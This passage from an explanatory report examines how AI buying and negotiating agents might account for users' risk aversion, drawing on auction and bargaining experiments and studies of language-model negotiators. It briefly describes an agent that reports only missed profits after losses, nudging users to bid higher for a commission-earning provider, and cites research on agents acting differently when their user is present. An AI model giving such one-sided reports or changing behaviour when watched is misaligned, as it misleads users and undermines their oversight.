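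In *Does regret matter in first-price auctions?*, Ratan and Wen (2016) also had people bid against programmed computers. They found no significant difference in bids between revealing the winning bid and keeping it secret.

### What an agent can infer from a high bid

People bid more than the risk-neutral amount in first-price auctions. In the first Prague version, which has the same rules as the grinder auction, the students bid about 70% of their value, which would be $280 for the grinder. The café owner's $300 is not unusual, so an agent has little reason to suspect that she is especially prone to regret.

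Some of this overbidding may come from the design of the experiments. Participants normally earn money only by winning, and those who lose know that the winner earned more. *Reservation values and regret in laboratory first price auctions* describes an experiment that removed both features without changing which bids maximise expected earnings, and bids were significantly lower. A café owner who is outbid on the grinder keeps her money and can look for another one, so laboratory bids may overstate how much people overbid outside the laboratory.

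The evidence that regret is the cause is weaker. In one-shot auctions, it comes mainly from the New York experiment, whose result the larger Prague study did not reproduce. Repeated auctions provide more support, but the replications covered only winner feedback.

A defender of regret theory can reply that these experiments test for regret only on the assumption that it hurts more when people see the figures, as Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok acknowledge. Losers may instead imagine what they missed, in which case feedback would make no difference even if everyone dreaded regret. Filiz and Ozbay offer a similar explanation for why their students bid slightly above 75% without feedback. The reply is reasonable, but if feedback makes no difference, researchers lose their main way of telling regret from risk aversion in a first-price auction. Under the regret formula, the Prague students who bid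 70.6% against a computer would mind a missed dollar 1.4 times as much as a lost one. Yet they knew they would never learn the winning bid, and risk aversion or a mistake would explain their bids equally well.

This makes it hard for an agent to "correct for regret". For the buyer in the worked example, removing all her supposed loser regret would lower her bid from 46 to 40. But the Penn State students who got no feedback still bid 71.5% of value, which would be about 43 for her item. Taking away loser feedback therefore removed only about half of the overbidding in the experiment that best supports the regret explanation, and none in Prague. An agent that lowers her bid to 40 also overrides whatever caused the rest of the overbidding, which could be a settled taste for certainty.

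The agent is also unlikely to find the answer in the user's own records. It could compare the café owner's bids in auctions that reveal the winning bid with her bids in auctions that don't, but she buys only a few machines a year, and the effect is too small to detect from so few bids. Long and Tong planned for 64 people making 100 decisions each, and an effect half as large as the original would take about four times as many people to detect as reliably.

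The expected-regret ratings also show why the agent should consider what caused a bid separately from how the user may feel about the result. The New York students expected considerable regret if they lost and saw that they could have won at a profit. The café owner may feel the same after losing with a bid of $200, even if regret did not influence her original choice of $300.

An agent that bids often for the same user also gives her feedback. If it reports how much profit she missed after every loss, but never how much she overpaid when she won, she gets the same kind of feedback as the Penn State students who bid the most. She might respond by raising her limits, which would benefit a provider whose commission grows with the price. Reporting both figures would be more balanced, and in the experiments people who saw both bid 1.5 to 4 points less than those who saw only what they had missed.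 None of the participants bid through an agent, so a provider would have to test whether its own users react the same way.

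## How a cautious user fares in a negotiation

A cautious bidder in a first-price auction pays more for a better chance of winning. A cautious negotiator may also get a worse price, because the other side can hold out for better terms once it knows how much the negotiator fears losing the deal.

### What caution costs

The seller of the used car can always get $8,000 from a dealer. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $10,000. Any price in between is better for both than no deal, so they have $2,000 to divide.

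The best-known theory of how two negotiators will divide what they are bargaining over comes from the mathematician John Nash, who in 1950 set four conditions for a reasonable agreement. As Volij and Winter (2002) explain in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, no other agreement may be better for both sides, and parties in identical positions must get the same utility. The result must also stay the same if options the parties would not have chosen are removed, or if someone's utility is measured on a different scale. Only one rule meets all four conditions. It multiplies the two parties' gains in utility over having no deal and picks the agreement with the highest product.

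Call the money to be divided 1. The cautious party gets a share x and values it at x^a, where a is between 0 and 1. The other party is risk-neutral and gets 1 − x. The Nash solution is the x that maximises

x^a × (1 − x)

A slightly larger x raises the first factor at a proportional rate of a/x and lowers the second at a rate of 1/(1 − x). The product is highest where the two rates are equal:

a/x = 1/(1 − x), which gives x = a/(1 + a)

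If the seller is risk-neutral too, a is 1, each side gets half, and the car sells for $9,000. If the seller's utility is the square root of the gain, a is 0.5, the seller gets one-third, and the price is $8,667, so caution costs the seller $333. If the buyer were equally cautious, the two would again split the money evenly.

Attitudes to risk affect how two parties divide a fixed sum because the talks may fail. At a price of $9,000, each side gains $1,000, and another $10 would be 1% more. The risk-neutral buyer would accept up to about a 1% chance of losing the deal to get it. The cautious seller's utility would rise by only 0.5%, so the seller would accept only half that chance and gives way first. At $8,667, another $10 is worth a risk of about 0.75% to either of them, so neither has a reason to give way.

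Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates it as the claim that a bargainer's opponent always does better when someone more risk-averse takes the bargainer's place. The same holds for a rival theory by Kalai and Smorodinsky, which gives each side the same fraction of the most utility it could have hoped for. Under that rule, the cautious seller would get 38% instead of a third.

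The amount a seller loses by being cautious depends on the form the caution takes. The $333 loss is for a seller who considers the gain from this sale on its own. If the seller's utility is instead the square root of total wealth, and that wealth is $50,000, caution lowers the price by only about $2.50. Rausser and Simon also show that the 1981 result depends on one person being more cautious than the other about every gamble. A person may be the tougher bargainer despite being more cautious about all gambles except those that could end in no deal or a very bad one. An agent that studies how its user chooses between fairly good outcomes may therefore learn little about how the user will bargain.

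Volij and Winter replace expected utility with a theory in which cautious people value every dollar equally but give bad outcomes extra weight. In this theory, two risk-averse bargainers following Nash's rule split the money the same way however cautious they are, but a model in which talks can break down at random gives very different results. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* shows that caution can raise a bargainer's payoff when the two sides take turns making offers and dislike delay.

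### When the agreement itself is risky

Caution can also help a user when an agreement might leave them worse off than no deal. Roth and Rothblum (1982) showed in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that the other side must then offer a more risk-averse person better terms to get them to agree.

Suppose the machine shop negotiates a fixed price for a job that is worth $100,000 to the customer and will cost the shop either $60,000 or $100,000, with equal chances. A risk-neutral owner would accept anything above the average cost of $80,000, and Nash's solution is halfway between that and $100,000, at $90,000. If the owner instead counts every dollar of loss double, the lowest acceptable price rises to $86,667 and Nash's solution rises to $93,333. If the customer knows how the owner feels about losses, an agent that bargained as if the owner were risk-neutral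 would settle for $3,333 less.

In *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014) studied deals in which one player received a fixed payment and the other kept whatever was left of a random sum. The players who bore the risk negotiated compensation for it.

### What happens when people bargain

Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker tested these predictions in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (1985), and *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) describes their method. Participants first made a series of risky choices, such as between $5 for certain and a lottery with prizes of $16 and $4. The experimenters then paired the more cautious people with bolder ones. Each pair bargained over how to divide lottery tickets, and a player's share of the tickets was their chance of winning a large prize instead of a small one. Players who couldn't agree each received a fixed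 sum. In one game this sum was smaller than the small prize. In the other it was larger, so a player who made a deal and then lost the lottery ended up with less than if there had been no deal.

In theory, the cautious player should get better terms in the first game than in the second, but the results supported this only modestly. In some earlier experiments, the players' knowledge of each other's prizes had mattered more. In one of them, one player could win $20 and the other $5. When the $5 player knew both prizes, the agreements clustered around two points. Some pairs agreed on equal chances of winning, and others gave the $20 player a 20% chance and the $5 player 80%, which made their average winnings equal. Attitudes to risk cannot explain the second cluster, because each player had only two possible outcomes. At stakes of a few dollars, a user's idea of a fair split may affect the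 price more than their caution does.

Beliefs about what happens if talks fail can matter more than caution. In *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, Dickinson had 63 pairs divide $2 in each of 15 rounds. In ten of the rounds, a random draw set the division if the pair failed to agree, and each person first stated what they expected from the draw. The typical participant was slightly risk-averse and too optimistic. With the more variable of the two draws used, each side expected about 17 cents more than the true average of $1, and 61% of rounds ended without agreement. When failure left both sides with nothing, 18% of rounds ended without agreement. Optimism made failure significantly more likely. Risk aversion had no significant effect on failure, but more risk-averse sellers settled on worse terms.

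An agent that corrects a cautious user's optimism but not their caution could leave them with a lower price. Dickinson gives the example of someone who will get either $100 or $200, with equal chances, if talks fail. A risk-neutral person would settle for $150, and a cautious person with square-root utility would settle for $146. If the cautious person overestimates the chance of $200 at 54%, they hold out for $150. Correcting only their estimate of the odds makes them willing to accept $146.

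### Sending a bolder agent

Suppose the cautious car seller leaves the negotiation to an agent that bargains as if it were risk-neutral, and the buyer knows this. The price in Nash's solution rises from $8,667 to $9,000, so the seller gains $1,000 instead of $667. The seller is as cautious as before and is better off by their own standards. The agent has departed from the seller's attitude to risk without treating it as a mistake. Economists call this use of an agent strategic delegation.

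The gain comes entirely from the buyer's response. The café owner's agent could not gain this way in the grinder auction, because her rival's bid did not depend on hers. Against the car buyer, an agent bolder than risk-neutral would do even better. If a is 2 and the two sides can agree only on definite prices, the formula gives the seller two-thirds of the gain from the sale and a price of $9,333.

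Thomas Schelling described the mechanism in *An Essay on Bargaining* in 1956. A negotiator can gain by giving up the power to make concessions, for example by sending an agent with instructions that are hard to change. If the buyer can see that the agent will refuse anything under $9,300, the buyer, who values the car at $10,000, does best to pay $9,300.

Software could make such commitments easier. *An Economy of AI Agents (2025)* argues that AI agents can commit in ways that humans can't. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence (2026)* reviews experiments in which people acted through programmed agents. The agents kept them from changing course mid-game, which limited emotional reactions to what others did. People also bargained more fairly through an agent than in person, so users who could send a very bold agent may not want to.

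### Why a bold agent can backfire

A buyer in a marketplace chat usually can't see the agent's instructions, and any agent can say its price is final. Suppose the agent refuses anything under $9,000, and the seller could otherwise have had $8,667 for certain. If the buyer gives way, the seller gains another $333. If the buyer walks away, the seller has to take the dealer's $8,000. Holding firm raises the seller's average gain if more than two-thirds of buyers give way. But a seller whose utility is the square root of the gain over $8,000 is better off only if more than 82% do.

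The seller's own attitude to risk therefore matters again whenever the buyer might not believe the agent. The agent can bargain boldly, but the seller bears the consequences if there is no deal. A seller who needs the money by Friday and has no dealer to fall back on may be unable to accept even a small chance of the negotiation failing.

When the two sides know little about each other, a bargainer may want to seem more risk-averse than they are, as in a model that the economist Martin Osborne analysed.

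Instructions that the user can revise are also a weak commitment. A buyer who expects the agent to consult the seller can wait for the seller to give in. Meta's Muse checks with its user before a purchase, which protects the user from unwanted deals, but if an agent also checked before refusing a deal, the other side would learn that a "no" is not final. Users may also soften a bold agent's offers themselves. In *Choose Your Agent (2026)*, 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI that served as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. The AI's proposals created more joint gains than the ones people made by hand. But when people could edit or ignore the proposals, they went back to the kind of trades they would have made without help. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around (2026)* addresses another problem, that an agent may behave differently when its user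 is present. A buyer therefore can't be sure that an agent that held firm alone will do so again.

If both sides send bold agents, they may fail to reach a deal that would have suited both. Nash's solution leaves this out because it assumes that the two sides always agree. Suppose the seller's agent can commit to a minimum of $9,300 and the buyer's agent to a maximum of $8,700, and each must decide without knowing the other's choice. If neither commits, each side gains $1,000. If only one does, that side gains $1,300 and the other $700. If both do, there is no sale. Committing raises the seller's average gain only if the chance that the buyer's agent has also committed is below 30%. For a seller with square-root utility, committing raises expected utility only if that chance is below about 14%.

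A provider that gave all its users bold agents would make these failures more common, even if each user had good reason to want one. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that an agent's value to its buyer depends on which agents other people buy.

### How language models bargain

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then met in 180,098 negotiations over the price of furniture, a lease or a job contract. A language model scored the instructions for warmth and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and pressing one's own interests. Agents with dominant instructions reached fewer deals but got better prices in them, while warm agents reached more deals on worse terms.

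When Vaccaro and colleagues also counted the failed talks, dominant agents still earned more in the price negotiations. Dominance had no significant benefit in the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading one issue against another. In Anthropic's Project Deal, asking for an aggressive style had no significant effect of its own. The competitors in Vaccaro's study had refined detailed instructions over several days, while Anthropic's employees had only given a short interview. A user who just tells an agent to be tough may not get the bold agent that strategic delegation requires.

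Without such instructions, the language models of 2024 tended to concede a lot. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people in the United States trade coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each of the other colours. Players alternated proposing trades over nine turns and kept the value they gained.

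The researchers then replayed the same games with groups of three GPT-4o agents, three Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, or three copies of a program written for the game, which they call a Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent estimated the other players' values from the trades they accepted and refused, then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain. The table gives the results for games with three colours. The first column shows the group's total gain as a share of the maximum possible, and the other columns describe the accepted trades.

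| | Share of possible gain | Proposer's average gain | Standard deviation of that gain | Chips offered per chip requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | $1.32 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | $0.84 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | $0.90 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | $1.85 | 0.94 |

People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o offered far more than it asked for. Its proposals varied little and were rarely refused, but they earned it little. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered. Other players often refused their proposals, but the agents still earned the most.

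GPT-4o's total was about the same as the human total, but it might still do worse than a person when bargaining for a user. Each GPT-4o agent was trading with two others like itself, so whatever one gave away, another received. A user whose agent made the same concessions to a tougher opponent would get nothing back.

Risk aversion could explain the small, safe trades, but Qian, Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the models may have learned from cooperative conversations to avoid friction, or may tend to avoid unequal outcomes. If either is the cause, telling the agent that its user is risk-neutral might not make it bargain harder. A second version of the agents, which drafted several proposals before choosing one, behaved much like the first.

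Models have improved a great deal since then, and newer ones may concede less. *When LLM Agents Negotiate (2026)* runs a broader test, with nine models in 2,160 negotiations between buyers and suppliers. It varies who makes the first offer and how patient each side is, and compares the results with what game theory prescribes. It also warns that the share of the gains an agent wins depends on its instructions as well as the model. To find out whether an agent concedes too much, a builder therefore has to test it with the instructions it will have in actual use, against opponents that negotiate differently.

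## Learning the user's attitude to risk

The bidding and bargaining formulas need a number for the user's attitude to risk, and few users could supply one. An agent can estimate it from the user's past bids and deals, from a questionnaire, from choices between gambles, or from written instructions. Each of these also reflects other things, such as how much the user wants the item or how well they write.

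### Working backwards from bids

If the café owner has bid in first-price auctions before, the agent can run the bidding formula in reverse. With N − 1 rivals whose bids are spread evenly upwards from zero,

ρ = (N − 1) × (v − b) / b

Her $300 bid against one rival gives a ρ of one-third if the grinder is worth $400 to her, but one-half if it is worth $450. The agent sees the bid but has to guess the value, so its estimate of ρ is sensitive to that guess.

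Her eBay history would help even less, because automatic bidding there is close to a second-price auction, where the best bid for an item of known value is the value itself. But in an experiment by the economist Shengwu Li that Shah and colleagues use as a benchmark, only about half of the bids matched the bidder's value, and about 40% were higher. Risk aversion either leaves the best bid in this format unchanged or lowers it, so an agent that took the high bids as a sign of caution would be wrong about its user.

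### Asking about gambles

A questionnaire can state the odds and the payoffs, so the agent doesn't have to guess either. One common task gives people 200 tokens and asks how many they want to wager. Half the time they get back 2.5 times the wager, and otherwise they lose it. Each token wagered returns 1.25 on average, so someone indifferent to risk wagers all 200. Someone whose utility is the square root of their final tokens picks the wager x that maximises

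½ × √(200 + 1.5x) + ½ × √(200 − x)

At the best wager, one more token adds as much utility in the good case as it removes in the bad one. This happens when 200 + 1.5x = 2.25 × (200 − x), so x is about 67. An agent can therefore convert the answer into a value of r for the bidding formula.

He, Shorrer and Xia used this task with 300 people in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2026). The 200 tokens were worth 20 cents, and someone who wagered 67 of them gave up about 3 cents of expected gain. A choice with so little at stake may be a poor guide to how the person feels about risk when buying a $4,000 espresso machine. A provider could ask about larger sums, but few could afford to pay out on the answers, and people may choose differently when the money is hypothetical.

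### Choices against written instructions

Most people who use an agent today just tell it what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an agent learns more from what its user says or from watching its user choose. They recruited US adults online and analysed the answers of 267.

Each person first chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, with each gamble's average payout, variability, and best and worst outcomes shown on screen. Two pairs were easy, usually because one gamble was plainly better. Five were hard, and six tested for known departures from expected utility theory. The person then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, while they could see their 13 choices. Finally, they made 13 new, similar choices. A cash bonus depended on one randomly drawn decision, either one of the person's later choices or one an agent had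 made for them, so people had a financial reason to write a useful prompt.

Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the early choices and another copy the prompt, then had each predict the later choices. They also tried other kinds of information.

| What the prediction used | Later choices matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
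| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, with a standard economic model instead of Claude | 75% |

The gap between choices and prompts is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small. Claude matched 65% without knowing anything about the person, so the prompt added 6 points and the choices added 9. Two choices were enough to equal the prompt if they came from the hard pairs or from the pairs that tested for departures from expected utility. Claude learned less from easy pairs, probably because nearly everyone answers them the same way.

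The economic model in the last row assumes expected utility with constant relative risk aversion and allows for random error. It did as well as Claude, so a builder who has a user's choices doesn't need a language model to interpret them. The economic model also produces the r that the bidding formula requires.

People's prompts did worse mainly because they left things out. They averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's, and mentioned "expected" and "value" far less often. Claude's prompts did about as well as the choices themselves, so words can describe a user's attitude to risk well. An agent could draft a description from a few of the user's choices and ask the user to check it, although GPT-5.4's drafts did no better than people's own prompts.

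The match rate counts every later choice as correct, including any that the person made carelessly or would regret. This makes it a fair test of an agent meant to carry out its user's attitude to risk but a poor test of one meant to correct that attitude, because a prompt such as "don't let me play it too safe" may describe what the person wants better than their choices do. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when people's statements and actions differ, it may be unclear which reflects their true preferences.

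### Allais-type patterns

Choices had the largest advantage for people whose decisions didn't fit expected utility theory. The economist Maurice Allais described such patterns in 1953. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. Now divide both probabilities by four, so that the options are a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Many people switch to the $40. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the original preference means that

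u(30) > 0.8 × u(40)

and dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(40)

Someone who follows expected utility theory would therefore stay with the $30, whatever the shape of their utility curve. Economists call the switch the common ratio effect.

The common consequence effect is similar. Someone chooses a certain $30 over a gamble that pays $40 with a 20% chance, $30 with a 75% chance and nothing otherwise. Both options include a 75% chance of $30. Removing it leaves a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. The shared part shouldn't affect the decision, so the theory rules out switching to the chance of $40 here too. People do tend to switch at some probabilities, though Ellis and Huang expected no such tendency at these.

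Ellis and Huang included these probabilities in their questions, along with others that tend to produce switches in the opposite direction. Each person could switch up to four times. A quarter never switched, 52% switched once or twice, and 23% switched three or four times. For people who never switched, choices and prompts worked about equally well. Each switch lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for prompts and 2.6 for choices.

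Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more to explain. Someone who follows expected utility only has to describe how they value money, while someone who doesn't may also have to describe how they weigh probabilities. Some of the switches could be noise, since a person who picked at random would make two of the four on average. But random answers should make predictions from either source worse, and it isn't obvious why they would hurt predictions from the prompt more.

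### Which source should win

Ellis and Huang also asked each person which of the two agents should decide for them. The agent with the choices was more accurate for 46% of people, the agent with the prompt was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Excluding ties, 56% of people picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.133). Most people chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those expectations were often wrong. An agent therefore gains little by asking its user whether to trust the choices or the prompt.

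The agent may have to choose between the sources, because they often conflict. The two copies of Claude made different predictions for 25% of the later choices. Given both the prompt and the choices, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these cases. GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own conflicts. Ellis and Huang plausibly attribute the difference to how the companies train their models, but they did not test this. Whatever the cause, switching models could change how cautiously a provider's agents act, even if users' instructions and histories stay the same. The provider can reduce this risk by setting a rule for conflicts or having the agent ask the user about them.

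### Instructions also reflect the writer

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's instructions mattered even though they all had the same goal. Imas, Lee and Misra had each participant write a playbook for an agent buying a 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it. The seller could always trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could always pay a dealer $22,000. Participants' bonuses grew with their agents' share of the $4,000 in between, and they could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their playbooks.

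The agents' results varied at least as much as when people negotiated with one another directly, and much of the variation depended on who wrote the instructions. That shouldn't have mattered if the agents simply pursued the goal. According to Imas's slides on the study, the writers' measured personal characteristics explain about 16.9% of the variation, and a numerical representation of the prompts' text explains 63%. The writers' gender and personality helped predict how well an agent did, although the agents had no information about either. Some of these differences were the reverse of those between human negotiators.

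Even with a common goal, a cautious person might have written cautious instructions, because failed talks earned nothing. But Imas and colleagues also found that people differ in what they call machine fluency, the ability to get an agent to pursue one's aims, and this makes written instructions hard to interpret. The instruction "get a fair price" could come from a user who is content with a modest deal or from one who doesn't know how to ask for a better one.

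An interview, like the one in Project Deal, may depend less on the user's writing. Asking for an aggressive style made no significant difference in Project Deal, but the goods, stakes and participants were too different from those in the car experiment to attribute this to the interview. Short interviews also miss things. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic took this as a sign of how well the agent had modelled his preferences, but the agent evidently hadn't learned that he already had a snowboard.

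### Why more data is not enough

Even a complete record of what a user does would not separate their goals from their errors. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in 2018, in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of a goal, R, and a planner, p, which is whatever procedure the person uses to turn a goal into actions. A pair explains the behaviour π if

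p(R) = π

Any behaviour can be explained as the pursuit of any goal, given the right assumptions about how the person turns goals into actions. The café owner may want profit but misjudge the odds, or she may want certainty and bid perfectly to get it. She may have no goal and bid three-quarters of an item's value out of habit. She may even want to lose money and always do the opposite of what would achieve that. With suitable details, each explanation predicts every bid she will ever make, so collecting more bids doesn't help the agent choose among them, even though they imply very different corrections.

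Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. A full account of a sensible goal and a realistic planner is enough to work out what the person will do. An absurd account, in which she wants nothing and simply behaves that way, can reuse the same calculation, so it is at most slightly longer, and simplicity gives the agent little reason to reject it.

People can work out what others want because they start with shared ideas about what humans care about and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these ideas normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. Their result doesn't rule out an agent learning a user's attitude to risk, but it does mean that someone has to choose the assumptions. For a commercial agent, this will usually be the provider.

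In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman assumed that people may have false beliefs and may give in to immediate rewards. Their program computes how people with different preferences, beliefs and weaknesses would act, then uses Bayes' rule to find the combinations that best explain the observed choices. Suppose someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A program that assumes perfect planning would infer that they wanted a doughnut all along, while this one can infer that they wanted the healthier meal but gave in. When the researchers showed similar choices to people, those people also explained them by such errors. The method can infer the wrong preferences if the person makes an error it doesn't allow for.

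The café owner's agent could make progress by assuming only that she understands stated odds and feels the same about risk in gambles and in auctions. Suppose she says $40 is the least she would accept for certain instead of a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. This makes r about 0.76, and the formula then gives a bid of $228 for the grinder. Her measured risk aversion therefore explains only $28 of the $100 by which her bid exceeds the risk-neutral bid. It would explain the full $100 only if she would accept as little as $12.50 instead of the coin toss. The other $72 must have another cause, such as loser regret, misjudged odds or a higher value for the grinder. The agent could not have learned this from the bid alone, because regret and risk aversion can produce the same bid. The calculation also relies on her answering honestly, which she may not do if she expects the agent to correct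 her.

### Telling a model to be cautious

If a builder puts the user's estimated risk attitude into the agent's instructions, a language model can apply it to decisions it shouldn't affect, such as bids in second-price auctions. The four older models that Zhu and colleagues tested in these auctions already bid too little, and bid even less when told to be risk-averse. Telling them to be risk-neutral, and to pay $5 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10, reduced the average shortfall from $2.67 to $1.82. When told to be risk-seeking and to pay $6 for the toss, Claude 3.5 Haiku went from bidding about $0.50 too little to $8.40 too much, for items worth at most $49. The other models reacted less.

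The same happened when the models ranked schools for a student, under rules that make an honest ranking best whatever the student's attitude to risk. Telling the models to be risk-averse raised the share of school pairs they put in the wrong order from 4.2% to about 19%. In the auctions, 99% of the plans that models wrote before bidding used risk-related words when they had this instruction, compared with 29% when they didn't.

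If the café owner tells such an agent that she is cautious, meaning that she hates to lose an auction, it may bid less on eBay and lose more often. Newer models that already bid close to an item's value may not make this mistake, but a builder should test them with the risk instruction included. It is safer to keep the user's attitude to risk out of the general instructions, store it as a number, and use that number only in calculations it should affect.

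### What users expect from the agent

Users may not think to describe their attitude to risk, because they assume the agent already shares it. In a study by He and colleagues, 300 participants made their own decisions about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy, then predicted what the AI chatbot GPT-4o would choose for a human user. They saw the chatbot's instructions, which contained nothing about the user's tastes, and earned a bonus for coming within 10% of its average answer.

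In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that the chatbot would choose as they did, so those who took more risks expected it to take more. This tendency was about as strong when He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict what other participants would do. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may choose more as people do. Users would still be wrong to expect a chatbot to share their own tastes, because a single answer can't suit users who want different things.

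He and colleagues describe the expected choice as

s × own choice + (1 − s) × average person's choice + k × the AI's bias

where the bias is the gap between what the AI chooses and what the average person would want. Someone with accurate expectations has an s of 0 and a k of 1. In their model, the harm from a wrong choice grows with the square of the error. A user with an s of one-half, facing an AI with no bias, therefore expects only a quarter of the harm that will come from their own tastes being unusual, and hands over too many decisions.

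Improving an agent can even leave users who underestimate its bias worse off. If it goes from bad to mediocre, they may start to rely on it when they would still do better without it. Users with very unusual tastes are less at risk, because they still expect the agent to get their choices wrong. The café owner, whose bids are fairly typical of those in experiments, may see no need to tell her agent how much she minds losing.

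## Telling a preference from a mistake

The café owner bid $300, which was $100 more than the risk-neutral bid, and her choices between gambles explained only $28 of the difference. To learn whether the other $72 is a mistake, the agent can compare her estimate of the odds with the record, check whether her caution makes sense at other stakes and in other formats, ask her to reconsider, or present the same sums to her without the risk. Each of these checks can also flag a preference as an error.

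### Does she have the odds right?

The agent can ask her how often a bid of $200 would win and compare her answer with past auctions.

Her caution may not come from a wrong belief, though. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) had people choose between a sure sum and a lottery for $30. The sure sum was always $1 more or $1 less than the lottery's expected value, so someone indifferent to risk would take it half the time. Before each choice, 666 participants filled in a table of the odds and payments of both options. They took the sure sum 74% of the time overall, 75% when they had filled in the table correctly and 67% when they had made an error. Misunderstanding the odds made people slightly less cautious, and most of the caution came from people who understood them.

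This check misses people who know the facts and still choose badly. Bernheim and colleagues also gave participants choices without risk, in which both options paid a fixed sum that took some arithmetic to work out. About a quarter of the wrong answers came from people whose tables were correct. The check can also raise false alarms, because the agent's records describe past auctions and the café owner may know that a rival café is about to open across the street.

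Asking her to rate her confidence is a poor way to catch mistakes that the odds check misses. Bernheim and colleagues' participants took the safer option in only 43% of the choices they rated below 50 out of 100 for confidence, compared with 78% of their other choices. Six hundred new participants then explained their doubts. For half of the risky choices they discussed, a top-rated reason was that the option they had picked might turn out badly. For only 22%, a top-rated reason suggested that they could have chosen better, such as not understanding the options. An agent that treated doubt as a sign of error would mostly change the choices of people who had knowingly taken a chance.

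### Does her caution make sense at other stakes?

In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin proved that if ordinary caution about small bets comes from a utility curve over total wealth, it implies absurd caution about large ones. In his best-known example, someone who would turn down a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100 at any level of wealth must also turn down a coin toss to win any amount, however large, or lose $1,000.

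The proof needs only a flattening curve. Call the utility of gaining the first $110 one unit. If the person were $110 richer, they would still refuse the toss, so a second $110 can add no more than the last $100 of the first $110 did, which is at most 10/11 of a unit. A third $110 adds at most 10/11 of that, and so on. However much the person wins, the total cannot exceed

1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units

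Losing $110 takes away at least 1.1 units of utility, and each further $110 lost takes away at least 10% more than the one before. After eight of these losses, the person has lost $880 and at least 12.6 units, which no prize can make up for.

The same reasoning applies to the grinder. Suppose the café owner's $300 bid came entirely from a curve over her total wealth, and that this curve made her equally averse to a given bet however rich she was. For $300 to be her best bid, the curve would have to bend so sharply that she would refuse a coin toss between losing $37 and winning $1 million, and nobody who runs a café is that cautious.

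Rabin concluded that the curvature of utility over total wealth cannot explain why people refuse small bets, and suggested that they mind losses more than they enjoy gains. He did not conclude that refusing is a mistake. In the main reply, James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj argued in 2006 that expected utility theory doesn't require utility to depend on total wealth. If it depends on the gain or loss from each decision, the absurd conclusion doesn't follow. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano instead questioned the premise that people would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, because there is little evidence for it.

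The bidding formula with r in it already uses Cox and Sadiraj's solution, because it applies the curve to the profit from a single auction. But it scales the café owner's caution in proportion to the value of what she is bidding on. With an r of one-third and one rival each time, she gives up $25 of expected profit on the $400 grinder, $250 on a $4,000 espresso machine and $25,000 on premises worth $400,000. If she accepts the first loss and is horrified by the last, the agent can conclude that no single r fits both purchases, but not that the $300 bid on the grinder was wrong.

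The test is more convincing for someone who bids often. Over a year of 100 auctions like the one in the worked example, bids of 40 earn 720 on average and bids of 46 earn 667. In a bad year, two standard deviations below average, the totals are 528 and 527. A buyer who fears a bad year therefore loses money on average by bidding 46 and gets almost no protection in return. This argument doesn't apply to a buyer who minds each loss as it happens.

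### Is she as cautious in another format?

In 2000, Mark Isaac and Duncan James compared how the same people behaved in two tasks. One was a first-price auction. In the other, each person owned a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of paying $4 and named the lowest price they would sell it for. The experimenters then drew a random price between $0 and $3.99. If it was at least the named price, the person sold the ticket at the drawn price. Otherwise, they kept it. The best strategy is to name what the ticket is worth to you, so a risk-averse owner should name less than $2.

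People who looked risk-averse in the auction tended to look risk-seeking when selling the ticket. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok report that a rise of 1 in the auction measure went with a fall of 0.3 in the ticket-selling measure (p = 0.04, leaving out one extreme participant). If the two measures had agreed, they would have risen together one for one.

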